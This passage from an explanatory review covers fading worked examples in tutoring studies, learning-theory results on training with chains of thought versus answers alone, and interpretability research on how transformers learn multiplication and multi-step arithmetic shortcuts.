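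As in the 2006 experiment, there was no reliable interaction on problems with a new structure. Slow fading also gave students 12 worked steps to read, compared with 6 for fast fading, so low-knowledge students may have benefited from seeing more steps rather than from the slower fading.

### Letting each student set the pace

A pretest measures a student only once, before the lesson starts. Adaptive fading keeps measuring during the lesson and removes steps when the student seems ready. Reisslein, Reisslein and Seeling tried a simple version with 65 high school students who had not studied circuits.

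The program first showed a complete example, then a problem with the last step left out. A student who correctly solved every missing step got one more to solve in the next problem. After a mistake, the next problem showed the solution up to and including the kind of step the student had got wrong. For instance, a student who added the currents incorrectly in the lamp problem would see steps 1 and 2 worked out in the next problem and solve only step 3.

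For the comparison group, the worked steps were faded out slowly on a fixed schedule. Both groups had a limit of eight problems and 20 minutes. The adaptive group did better on both familiar problems and problems with a new structure. But students in the adaptive group who made no mistakes started solving problems on their own sooner than the fixed schedule allowed, so a faster fixed schedule might have closed part of the gap.

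Ron Salden and colleagues based adaptive fading on students' explanations instead. Their lessons began with the answers already worked out, so at first students had no answers of their own to assess. The researchers used Cognitive Tutor software to teach geometry to 57 students at a German secondary school. For example, if two angles together made a right angle and one measured 60 degrees, the worked step would give 90 − 60 = 30 degrees for the other, and the student would have to name the principle, complementary angles. One group had worked steps removed according to how well each student explained them. Another had them removed on a fixed schedule, and a third solved every step from the start.

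In *Measuring Learning Progress via Self-Explanations versus Problem Solving*, Otieno, Schwonke and colleagues (2011) report that students with adaptive fading did better than the other two groups combined, by d = 0.49 immediately after the lesson and d = 0.59 a week later. Each group had 19 students, so these estimates are imprecise. The immediate result is statistically significant at the usual threshold only if one assumes in advance that adaptive fading could not do worse.

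Otieno and colleagues then reanalysed the experiment to see which mistakes during the lesson were associated with poor learning. The more often students gave wrong reasons, the lower they scored on the immediate test, with correlations of −0.65 for near transfer and −0.48 for far transfer. The correlations for wrong answers were only −0.34 and −0.18. Students' reasons therefore predicted their scores better than their answers did, even though they could choose the reasons from a list. However, the program supplied many of the answers in two of the groups, which left fewer wrong answers to count.

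Evidence from classrooms is less consistent. In *Does learning from worked-out examples improve tutored problem solving?*, Renkl, Schwonke and colleagues describe an experiment with 51 tenth-grade students in Pennsylvania. On a delayed test, students given adaptively faded examples did much better than those who used the ordinary tutor (d = 0.96), but that comparison involved only about 22 students. Three of the project's four laboratory experiments on faded examples that did not adapt to the student found no difference in test scores from ordinary tutored problem solving, though in one of those three, students given faded examples finished sooner.

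### Other explanations for the reversal

Extra steps might harm knowledgeable students by taking time away from practice rather than by overloading working memory. In ACT-R, a theory of skill associated with the psychologist John Anderson, learners first copy specific examples and then form rules they can put into words. With practice, they learn to apply those rules quickly and with little attention. Examples matter most at the beginning, and students past that stage need practice instead.

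The 2007 experiment on pace offers only limited evidence against this explanation, because it matched how many steps students solved but not which ones. Every student solved 12 steps, and high-knowledge students with slow fading scored lower than those without worked steps, even though they had extra steps to read. But students with slow fading solved the first step only twice and the last step six times, while students without worked steps solved each of the three steps four times. Students without worked steps also solved four whole problems instead of two. This uneven practice could explain at least some of the difference in scores. To rule it out, a researcher would have to match which steps students solved as well as how many.

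Motivation may also explain why showing the steps stops helping. Self-determination theory holds that people are more motivated when they feel competent, connected to others and free to act for themselves. Learning & the Brain notes that heavy support may help a novice feel competent but reduce an expert's sense of autonomy. Kalyuga sees this as adding to his own explanation, because poorly matched guidance could discourage students as well as overload them.

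Reisslein, Sullivan and Reisslein surveyed their students before the final test. Of the high-knowledge students with slow fading, 22 percent said the pace was too slow, while 42 percent of the low-knowledge students without worked steps said it was too fast. These complaints match the scores, but students may have disliked the pace because they were learning less. In the survey, pace also had no significant effect on students' willingness to keep studying the subject, whatever they already knew. That is some evidence against boredom as the main cause, at least in a lesson of about 15 minutes, though boredom might matter more over a school term.

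Productive failure, an approach developed by the learning scientist Manu Kapur, poses a different challenge. Students first attempt a problem they don't yet know how to solve, and a teacher explains the solution afterwards. The failed attempts are supposed to bring out what students already know and where it falls short, so they understand the explanation better. Like expertise reversal, this suggests that trying a problem before seeing its solution can help. But productive failure is meant for novices, who should see the solution first according to cognitive load theory.

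The low-knowledge engineering students who solved problems before seeing examples had the lowest average near-transfer score of any group, but this is a poor test of productive failure because they rarely failed. They had read an introduction to circuits, and they solved an average of 10.55 of the 12 practice steps correctly. The program also gave the correct answer after a single attempt at each step, so nobody could spend long exploring a wrong idea. The two studies mentioned earlier come closer to testing productive failure. In both, students did worse if they received a worked solution only after failing at a problem, which suggests that failure followed by a solution is not enough by itself. A teacher who explained what the students' own attempts had missed might get a better result.

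### Predictions for other learners

If these findings carry over to other learners, worked steps should help most when the learner cannot yet do the kind of task being taught. A fair test would measure skill at that kind of task rather than general ability, since the same person can be an expert at one task and a novice at another. It would also compare learners with and without the steps at several skill levels, because an overall average can hide gains at one level and losses at another.

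Removing the steps should then work better than showing them throughout. How much better may depend on why the reversal happens. If redundant steps harm students only by taking up working memory or boring them, they may not harm a learner without those limits. If they harm students by reducing practice, they could also harm any learner that must eventually produce the whole solution alone.

How quickly steps are removed should depend on the learner's progress, because the schedule that worked best for low-knowledge engineering students worked worst for their high-knowledge classmates. The geometry experiment suggests checking more than the final answer before removing a step, since a learner who gets 30 degrees but cannot say why may still need to see that step.

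## Can a reasoning procedure be learned from its answers alone, in principle?

The ballot-box problem showed that one answer can fit several rules and that further answers rule some of them out. Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, covers both how many answers it takes before only good rules remain and how much computation a learner needs to find one. A small number of answers can single out the right rule even when the usual training methods have almost no chance of finding it.

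### One rule applied many times

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the mathematical model that much of this work uses. A rule takes a string of tokens and produces one more token, which is added to the end of the string. The same rule is then applied to the longer string, and the process stops after T rounds. The T new tokens are the chain of thought, and the last of them is the answer. A language model writes in much the same way, because it uses the same weights for every token.

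For example, a rule might read only the last two digits of a string and append 1 if they differ or 0 if they match. Starting from 10, it appends 1, 1 and 0. After three steps (T = 3), the chain is therefore 110 and the answer is its last digit, 0. A training example would pair 10 with 0 if it gave only the answer, or with 110 if it gave the whole chain.

A rule that reads the last two digits can write either 0 or 1 after each of the four possible pairs, so there are 16 such rules. Eight of them give the answer 0. Only two fit the chain, because it shows what the rule writes after 10, 01 and 11, but not after 00.

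In this model, a single rule from a known set produces every training example. The test scores only the learner's final answers to new questions, even if the learner trained on whole chains of reasoning.

### Counting the examples

The sample complexity of a problem is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a chosen standard. The standard sets a maximum error rate on new questions, ε, and a maximum probability, δ, that an unlucky set of examples leaves the learner above that rate. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the learner needs enough examples to have at least a 99 percent chance of getting at least 95 percent of new questions right.

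For a set of N rules, Joshi and colleagues show that

(2/ε) × (log N + log(1/δ))

answers are enough, however long the chain is. So answers alone can always identify a good rule if the set is finite. The number may be impractical, though. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can express up to 2 to the power of 16 billion rules, and for an error rate of 10 percent the formula gives more than 200 billion examples.

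For sets with infinitely many rules, theorists use the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which every possible pattern of yes and no answers is matched by some rule in the set. For example, rules of the form "yes if the number is at least c" can give either answer for a single number. But for any two numbers, such as 3 and 5, no such rule answers yes for the smaller and no for the larger, so the VC dimension of this set is 1. When a rule produces its answer in a single step, the sample complexity is proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where d is the VC dimension.

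### What the chain saves

Longer procedures can take more examples to learn from answers alone. Joshi and colleagues proved that a learner with answer-only data needs at most about d × T examples, and that some sets of rules require that many. With whole chains, about d × log T are enough. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran improved both results in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026). They showed that with whole chains, the number of examples doesn't grow with T if the VC dimension is finite. With only the answers, the number can stay constant, grow in proportion to T, or grow at almost any rate in between, depending on the set of rules.

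In an example adapted from their proof, a rule contains a sequence of 200 digits. The first 100 are zeros, and the learner doesn't know the rest. Each question is a string of 1 to 100 zeros. The rule continues the sequence from that point for 100 steps, and the answer is the last digit it produces. The answer to a string of 30 zeros is digit 130, and the answer to a string of 31 zeros is digit 131. Each answer reveals one unknown digit, so after nine answers at least 91 are still missing.

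A chain reveals much more than an answer alone. The chain that follows 30 zeros runs from digit 31 to digit 130, so it also contains the answers to all the shorter questions. After seeing chains for nine randomly chosen questions, the learner can go wrong on a tenth question only if it is longer than the other nine, which happens at most one time in ten. That limit would be the same if the sequence had two million digits and the chain had a million steps.

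Hanneke and colleagues show that when more of the digits are fixed in advance, the number of answers needed to learn from answers alone can grow more slowly than the length of the chain. If only about √T of any T consecutive digits can vary, a learner needs about 10 times as many answers for a chain 100 times as long. If the number of digits that can vary stays the same as the chain gets longer, the number of answers needed also stays the same. They also proved that no single measure like the VC dimension can both identify every set of rules with slower than proportional growth and put a useful limit on that growth.

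*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) addresses the remaining question of whether learning a whole chain ever takes more examples than learning to produce a single token. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) shows that when every token is 0 or 1, a simple method can learn the whole chain from as many examples as a single token requires, up to a constant factor. The method fits several rules to random resamples of the training chains and takes a majority vote on each token. A chain of 1,000 tokens with δ = 0.05 needs only 16 rules.

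These theorems concern the worst case. Some set of rules and some mix of questions require growth proportional to T, but school arithmetic and law may not. The theory also assumes that each question has exactly one correct chain, although most mathematical theorems have many valid proofs.

A polished solution, such as a finished proof, contains many steps, so it lies somewhere between the two kinds of data in the theory, bare answers and whole chains. Hanneke and colleagues nonetheless compare learning from answers to seeing only a master's finished proofs. The chain in the theory is also faithful by definition, because it is the computation that produced the answer, whereas a person's written explanation may not reflect how they reached theirs.

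### How much information a chain adds

A training example that includes a chain of reasoning can be worth many answer-only examples, or hardly more than one. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) measures the difference by how quickly chains reveal that a rule is wrong. For example, a wrong rule might give the wrong answer to 1 percent of questions but differ from the right rule in its chain or answer on 40 percent. The chance that ten examples all fail to contradict the wrong rule is about 90 percent if they show only answers (0.99¹⁰) and about 0.6 percent if they include chains (0.6¹⁰).

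The CoT information between two rules is

I = −log P(same chain and same answer),

where P is the probability over randomly chosen questions. For these two rules it is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. To get a figure for a whole set, Altabaa and colleagues compare the right rule with every rule whose answers are wrong more than a fraction ε of the time. The smallest value, I(ε), belongs to the bad rule that is hardest to detect.

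If d measures the size of the set (log N for a set of N rules), the number of examples needed then grows as d/I(ε) with chains and as d/ε with answers alone. If the wrong rule above were the hardest to detect at an error rate of 1 percent, learning from answers alone would take about 50 times as many examples as learning from chains.

I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so chains cannot increase the number of examples needed as long as some rule in the set produced them, but they may not reduce it either. If every rule restates the question before answering, the chains are identical and only the answers can show that a rule is bad. Chains also don't help if every way of writing them can be combined with every way of answering, because learning one then gives no information about the other. But if the chain states the entire rule, a single example is enough.

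Chains can harm learning when no rule in the set could have produced them. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some rule matches all the answers but none matches the chains. In that case, choosing a rule by how well it reproduces the chains is no better than choosing at random, and the learner should ignore the chains. An expert's explanation could cause a similar problem if it relies on steps the model can't perform.

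Altabaa and colleagues tested their measure on two small problems. In the first, the rules were automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a string and then accept or reject it, and the chain listed those states. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that one chain would be worth about 600 answers. In simulations, chains cut the number of examples needed by a factor of 100 to 1,000. In the second problem, each new digit depended on a weighted sum of the last eight. The theory predicted a factor of about 6, and the simulations gave about 5.

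Most of the information in the automata's chains came from the early states, so a learner lost little when the researchers cut off the end. This is mildly encouraging for learning from incomplete solutions. But experts leave out steps throughout, including at the beginning, and the simulation did not test this.

### Enough examples, but no easy way to find the rule

All these results count examples and ignore the computation needed to find a rule that fits them. Joshi and colleagues show that this computation can be infeasible for linear threshold rules, which output 1 if a weighted sum of the last d digits reaches some threshold and 0 otherwise. About d² answers are enough to identify a good rule, however long the chain is. But if certain small circuits are hard to learn, no algorithm can find such a rule from answers alone in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power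 of the problem's size). The hardness of learning those circuits would follow from the security of RSA encryption or from several other common assumptions.

The same problem becomes easy when the model trains on whole chains. Each token in a chain gives a separate inequality that the weights must satisfy, and a standard technique, linear programming, solves such systems efficiently. Joshi and colleagues think this reduction in computation may be the biggest advantage of training on chains.

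The parity problem is a small example of the same split between examples and computation. Each question is a string of 20 binary digits. The answer is whether the number of 1s in ten fixed positions is odd or even, and the learner isn't told which ten. There are 184,756 ways to choose them. On random strings, any two different choices give the same answer exactly half the time, so each new answer eliminates about half of the remaining wrong choices. After 25 answers, the chance that any wrong choice remains is below 1 percent.

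Gradient training, the standard way to train neural networks, makes many small changes to a network, each in the direction that most reduces its error, instead of going through the choices one by one. This works well when a nearly right guess scores better than a completely wrong one, but in parity, a guess that includes nine of the ten correct positions and one wrong one still gets exactly half of the answers right, the same as flipping a coin. The direction of each change is therefore almost the same whichever ten positions are correct, so training on answers gets almost no signal about which ten they are.

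*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) adds intermediate steps that each combine only two bits. The chain gives the parity of the first two hidden bits, then of the next two, and so on, and then combines these results in pairs. If the first four hidden bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the first pair is odd, the second is even, and the four together are odd. Ten hidden bits take nine steps. For the first step, the learner has to find the right pair among 190. Later steps have more pairs to choose from because they can also use earlier results, but the total across all nine steps is only 2,514.

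The gap widens quickly as the strings get longer.

| | 20 bits, 10 hidden | 200 bits, 100 hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Possible choices of hidden positions | 184,756 | about 9 × 10⁵⁸ |
| Answers that leave less than a 1 percent chance of a wrong choice surviving | 25 | 203 |
| Two-bit steps in the chain | 9 | 99 |
| Pairs to consider across all steps | 2,514 | 3,097,149 |

Identifying the hidden positions in the longer string takes only about eight times as many answers, but searching through all the choices is now infeasible. With the steps, an ordinary computer can still do the search.

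Wies and colleagues proved a version of this for neural networks. A simple recurrent network (one that reads a sequence token by token) trained with the intermediate steps learns parity in a number of updates polynomial in the length of the string. Without those steps, a result by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues implies that gradient training does no better than guessing unless the number of updates is exponential in that length. The steps help mainly because the bound on training time grows exponentially with the number of inputs one step depends on. Each step in the chain depends on two inputs, while an answer produced directly depends on half the string.

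At test time the network has to build on its own earlier steps, so one mistake can cause others. Wies and colleagues prove that the error rate of the final answer cannot exceed the sum of the error rates of the steps. If each of nine steps is wrong 0.1 percent of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 0.9 percent of the time.

They also ran the experiment with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer the size of BERT-base, an early language model, learned 32-bit parity easily with intermediate steps. Without them, it had learned nothing about the task after more than two million training steps.

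Parity is unusual in that each answer is a linear equation in the unknown positions, so ordinary algebra would find them quickly from a few dozen answers. The difficulty comes from gradient training. Wies and colleagues note that the negative result covers only full gradient descent, which uses all the data for every update. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a sample for each update, can learn parities from carefully designed starting weights.

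Their main theorem goes beyond parity and gradient training. Any calculation that a computer can do in polynomial time breaks down into simple logic operations with a few inputs each. A network that trains on the result of every operation can learn the whole calculation efficiently. Under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory, some of these calculations are impossible for any efficient algorithm to learn from answers alone. Joshi and colleagues prove a related result for programs. When a learner trains on whole chains, the number of examples it needs can depend on the program's length rather than the program's running time, and it can find the program in time polynomial in that running time.

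The full benefit requires a training set that records every small operation, which is far more than an expert normally writes down. If the parity chain gave only one intermediate result, covering the first five hidden bits, the learner would face 15,504 choices for that step instead of 190. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate results could be enough.

### When a reward for the right answer is enough

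In the theorems so far, the learner has to match a given answer or chain. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) argues that an outcome reward can work nearly as well as process supervision, which scores each step, at least in the amount of data needed.

They start with attempts for which only the total score is known, and fit step scores that add up to those totals. If two attempts differ in a single step and score 0.9 and 0.5, that step must account for the difference of 0.4. Any method designed for step scores can then use the fitted ones. For n attempts of H steps each, this adds an error at most proportional to H^(3/2)/√n. Keeping the bound the same when the number of steps doubles requires eight times as many attempts, which is a large increase but far from exponential growth.

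The result requires the attempts to include each useful step in each situation often enough, but not every complete solution. A task with 20 steps and two options at each step has 1,048,576 complete paths, yet random attempts take any given option at any given step about half the time. This helps only if different paths lead to the same situations. For a language model, the situation is everything written so far, so only one path leads to each. Covering the steps is then as hard as covering whole solutions, which weakens the guarantee for both process supervision and outcome rewards.

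Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also assume that an attempt's total score is the sum of its step scores. But an outcome reward can give full marks to a flawed attempt, as in the 12 × 34 example, so step scores fitted to those marks may not reward valid reasoning. The guarantee applies to a fixed collection of attempts. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that outcome rewards can be exponentially worse than feedback on each step when a learner has to gather its own attempts.

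Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, ask when an outcome reward leads a model to the right steps. In their simplified model, the language model already has a collection of skills and picks one at each step. Training keeps only the attempts with right answers and makes the choices in them more likely. What happens to a choice depends on its task-advantage ratio,

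ρ = P(right answer if the model makes this choice) / P(right answer if it makes a different one).

On average, training makes the choice more likely if ρ is above 1 and less likely if ρ is below 1. For example, ρ is 1.5 for a choice that leads to the right answer 60 percent of the time when the alternatives do so 40 percent of the time.

Barzilai and colleagues prove that training finds the right sequence if every correct choice keeps a ratio of at least 1 + α, for some positive α, and every wrong choice stays below 1. The number of training rounds grows roughly as (1 + 1/α) × S², where S is the number of steps. That number is manageable if each mistake reduces the chance of success by a fixed proportion. For example, if the model recovers from any one mistake 80 percent of the time, α is at least 0.25 and 1 + 1/α is at most 5, however many steps there are.

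Parity has no such advantage. Barzilai and colleagues consider a model that goes through the string deciding whether to count each bit, at first at random. With 20 bits, a correct decision about one bit helps only if the other 19 are also correct. Otherwise the final answer is right half the time. The correct decision therefore raises the chance of success from 50 percent to about 50.0001 percent, which makes α equal to 1/524,288. Barzilai and colleagues expect real reasoning problems to be easier to learn, since a wrong step usually makes a wrong answer more likely. That seems reasonable for many problems, but it is an assumption and not part of the proof.

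A reward for right answers can also strengthen a wrong procedure. In another of their examples, the model has to write two digits, each a 1 or a 2. Writing 1 twice is always right, writing 2 twice is right for half of the questions, and a mixture is always wrong. Let p be the probability that the model writes 1 at each step. After writing a 1 first, it succeeds with probability p, and after writing a 2 first, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. These are equal when p is 1/3. If p is above 1/3 when training begins, the model learns the correct procedure. If p is below 1/3, the model settles on writing 2 twice and stays right only half the time.

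Both models receive the same reward for the same answers, so what they learn depends on what they could already do. This is consistent with the finding that the small Llama model made substantial progress from weak rewards only after supervised fine-tuning on explicit reasoning traces. In Barzilai and colleagues' positive theorem, the model starts with all the necessary skills, so the theorem covers learning to combine them but not acquiring a missing one.

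## What does a network trained only on answers compute?

The theorems about learning from answers mostly concern the worst case, so they don't establish what a particular network learns. Researchers can find out by training a network on a task whose steps are well known and examining what it computes. Multiplication is a good choice because every digit of a product follows from a method taught in school.

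In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 multiplications of four-digit numbers. When the examples contained only questions and answers, the network got less than 1 percent of new products right. An identical network got 100 percent right when its training examples included written steps, which the researchers gradually removed during training. Neither network wrote any steps during the test.

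On this task, training on answers alone did not teach the network to produce them. The answer-only network had not even memorised its training examples, since it got only about 1 percent of those right. Its results stopped improving after 13 passes through the data, although training continued to 60. A network with 12 layers did just as badly.

### Removing the steps during training

A model uses implicit chain of thought when it trains on written steps but answers without writing any. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the idea by training one network to imitate the internal states of another that wrote out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) found a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They start training with complete written steps and delete them from the left, a few tokens at a time. Bai and colleagues later used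 this method.

For 12 × 34, the steps are the partial products 48 and 360. All numbers are written with the units digit first, because carrying starts from the units.

| Stage | Question | Steps in the training example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | none | 8 0 4 |

At stage 1, the network has to continue from the second digit of 48, so it must already have worked out the product without writing the first digit. By stage 6, it has to do everything internally. Deng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers.

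| Digits in each number | Correct after training on answers only | Correct after gradual removal of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

The answer-only score for four digits is well above the one Bai and colleagues found. Deng and colleagues started with a network already trained on ordinary text and gave it ten times as many multiplications. Either difference could explain the higher score.

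The method also fails easily. Deng and colleagues normally removed eight tokens per pass through the data, and training on seven-digit numbers failed when they removed 16. Removing steps from the end instead of the beginning worked much worse. The researchers suspect that a network can spread the early steps over the positions of the question but must fit the late steps into the few positions just before the answer. Even at the normal pace, one run on nine-digit numbers succeeded while another, which differed only in its random starting point, failed.

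Gradual removal helped less on word problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B got 38 percent right after training on answers only, 51 percent after gradual removal and 68 percent when it could write its steps. For Phi-3, a model about half the size, the figures were 28, 31 and 74 percent.

### The digits that the network never learned

Long multiplication builds the answer column by column. Let a₀ be the units digit of the first number, a₁ its tens digit and so on, with b₀, b₁, … for the second number. Column k of the answer needs three quantities:

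- the running sum, tₖ = (the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁
- the digit to write down, cₖ = tₖ mod 10 (the last digit of tₖ)
- the carry to the next column, rₖ = (tₖ − cₖ)/10

For 12 × 34, the units column has no incoming carry and gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. With that carry, the hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

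The running sum contains all the information from earlier columns that is needed to compute later ones. Without it, a network has to combine more products directly for each successive digit. The units digit of a product depends on one pair of digits, the tens digit on three, the hundreds digit on six and the thousands digit on ten.

With four-digit numbers, the answer has eight digits. The answer-only network quickly learned the units, the tens and the leading digit, and later the hundreds. It never learned the four digits from the thousands to the millions. The leading digit is probably easy because the rough size of the numbers usually determines it. For example, 8,331 × 5,015 is a little over 8,000 × 5,000, or 40 million, so it starts with a 4.

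The network got about 81 percent of individual digits right, but almost no complete answers. Someone who looked only at the digit score might conclude that the network had nearly learned to multiply.

### Finding the partial products inside the network

Bai and colleagues changed one digit of a question at a time and measured how much the network's scores for each answer digit moved. In the network trained with steps, the changes followed the pattern that long multiplication requires. In the answer-only network, the links between the low-value digits of the question and the middle digits of the answer were missing.

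They also fitted a probe, a simple formula that estimates some quantity from a network's internal numbers, in this case the running sum. Its estimates were much more accurate for the network trained with steps. A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so this result would be weak evidence alone, but it agrees with the effects of changing the digits.

The researchers traced the successful network's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from one position in the text to another, to see how it obtained the running sum. In 8,331 × 5,015, for example, the hundreds digit depends on 3 × 5, 3 × 1 and 1 × 0, which add up to 18, and on a carry of 1 from the tens column. The total is 19, so the digit is 9.

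Heads in the first layer paired up the digits and stored the pairs at different positions in the sequence. The pair for 3 × 5 was at the last digit of the second number, and the pairs for 3 × 1 and 1 × 0 were at its hundreds digit. The two pairs that determine the carry were at the units digit of the answer. When the network reached the answer's hundreds digit, heads in the second layer collected the pairs from those positions. Similarly, a pupil writes partial products on paper and adds them up later.

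### Training on the running sum

If the answer-only network failed because it had no running sum, then teaching it that one quantity should be enough. Bai and colleagues added a second target to its training, called an auxiliary loss. At each digit of the answer, two attention heads in the second layer also had to predict the running sum:

total loss = answer loss + λ × average of (predicted running sum − true running sum)²,

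where λ sets how much the second target counts. The two-layer network then got 99 percent of products right, although it never saw a written step.

So a two-layer network could do four-digit multiplication without writing out intermediate steps. It had lacked a training signal for the intermediate values. To supply it, the researchers had to carry out the long multiplication for every training example, which gave the network eight extra numbers per answer. These numbers are another form of process data, and they help for much the same reason as the intermediate results in the parity problem.

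The remedy also requires someone to know which intermediate value matters, which is easy for multiplication. A developer who has only a doctor's diagnoses would have to find out which intermediate judgements led to them before adding a similar target.

### Networks that did learn to multiply from answers

Other networks have learned multiplication from answers alone. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, an earlier model with 2 billion parameters, which reached 95 percent accuracy on four-digit numbers and 90 percent on five-digit numbers without written steps. Its training data mixed shorter and longer calculations.

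A large network was not essential either. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (2023), Shen, Bubeck and colleagues trained a network the size of GPT-2 Small on 300,000 multiplications of numbers with one to five digits. They varied only how they wrote the examples. Some versions added zeros so that all numbers had the same length (1,001 became 01001), and some reversed the digits of the answer.

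| Format | Correct, four-digit numbers | Correct, five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8% | 1% |
| Reversed answer | 28% | 2% |
| Added zeros | 73% | 59% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |

With both changes and longer training examples, the network was almost perfect up to 12 digits. Shen and colleagues think the added zeros help by letting a single rule cover both easy and hard problems. The easy problems may also supply missing steps. For example, the answer to 12 × 4, 48, is also a partial product of 12 × 34, and the added zeros put its digits in the same places. Deng and colleagues left shorter numbers out of their training data, so it had no problems like 12 × 4.

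Spaces between digits can affect how well a network learns to multiply. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer network on a million four-digit multiplications, again with answers only. It got 1 percent right without spaces between the digits and 89 percent right with them. Two more runs with spaces reached 80 and 78 percent, but the researchers ran the version without spaces only once.

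They suggest that the space gives the network a free position to prepare the next digit. Without it, the same position has to both represent one digit and predict the next. The successful network learned the outer digits of the answer first and the middle ones last. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) found a similar order when one of the numbers had a single digit.

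The internal states at the spaces also contained the carry. Satariyan and colleagues tested this by activation patching, which replaces part of a network's internal state with the state from another problem. They paired problems in which the digit products in a column had the same or nearly the same sum but the carries differed. For the thousands digit, when they replaced the state at one space after the fifth layer, the network produced the digit implied by the other problem's carry 84 percent of the time. The network had therefore learned to compute something like the running sum, even though the running sum was not a training target.

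Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that distant digits matter in multiplication only because of how people lay the problem out for a transformer. Wei placed all the products of single binary digits on a two-dimensional grid, where each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. After training on numbers of up to six binary digits, a 321-parameter network applied repeatedly to the grid multiplied numbers of 4,096 binary digits without error.

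This supports the point about layout but is weak evidence about learning from answers, because Wei trained the network on the correct result of every step and the grid already contained the partial products. Transformers learned the single steps on the same grid but failed when they had to repeat them on larger grids, so layout was not enough for them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) also proves a limit on computing a digit of a long product directly, at least for a simplified kind of transformer, and this limit holds however the positions are labeled.

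### Multiplication in current models

Several large models can now multiply four-digit numbers without writing any steps. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 such problems and had them answer immediately. Qwen3.5-397B got 99.3 percent right, GPT-5.5 98.5 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 96.0 percent, but Claude Opus 4.5 got 71.8 percent and GPT-5.2 33.2 percent. In 2023, Shen and colleagues measured 5 percent for GPT-4.

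Models that can write out their work handle much longer numbers. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025) informally tested models on seven multiplication problems, five times each. According to a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 answers right, including the product of two nine-digit numbers.

Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, found that the accuracy of slightly older models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash often approached zero on problems harder than roughly multiplying two five-digit numbers containing no zeros. When Gemini 2.5 Pro added long numbers in *AI-rithmetic* (2026), carrying errors and misaligned digits made up 92.4 percent of its mistakes.

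The new scores show that a transformer can multiply four-digit numbers internally. But these models also trained on large amounts of written working, so the scores don't show that a transformer can learn to do this from answers alone.

### Shortcuts in problems with several steps

The multiplication network of Bai and colleagues failed on nearly everything. A faulty method is harder to detect when the network gets many answers right. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) produced both a sound method and a faulty one in 12-layer GPT-2 networks trained from scratch.

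The problems were chains of small sums, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = b + 4, what is c? The network trained on problems with one to five steps and had to give the answer without writing out the steps. When the steps were always listed in the order of calculation, it solved every test problem with up to five steps. On problems longer than any in its training, it got 99 percent right with six steps and nearly 90 percent with seven.

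Activation patching suggested that this network worked step by step. Each result appeared at the end of its step, and the network then carried it into the next step. When the researchers stopped the network from using information from the previous step, it could no longer solve the problems.

Lin and colleagues then shuffled the order of the steps in the training problems. The new network got only about 40 percent of five-step problems right, and putting the steps back in order for the test barely helped. Its accuracy depended on how many steps subtracted a variable from a number. On five-step problems with the steps in order, the network got 92 percent right if no step did this, 20 percent if one did and 4 percent if two did.

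This pattern suggests that the network uses a shortcut, ignoring the variables and combining the numbers with their signs. In the example above, the shortcut gives the correct answer, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the second step is b = 12 − a instead, the shortcut gives 6 + 2 − 12 + 4 = 0, but the correct answer is 8.

The training data included such problems. A variable followed the minus sign in about a quarter of the steps, so nearly a third of five-step problems had no such step. Most of the network's correct answers were on those problems. The shortcut worked often enough to lower the training loss, and further training on problems where it failed did not replace it with a better method.

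Large models from 2024 had the same weakness when they answered without written steps. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 percent to about 30 percent when two steps subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems without such subtractions. Newer models differ widely on a related task with five to seven nested operations. Baherwani and colleagues report 99.8 percent accuracy for GPT-5.5 but 18.9 percent for Qwen3.5-397B, which was nearly perfect at multiplication.

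### Grokking

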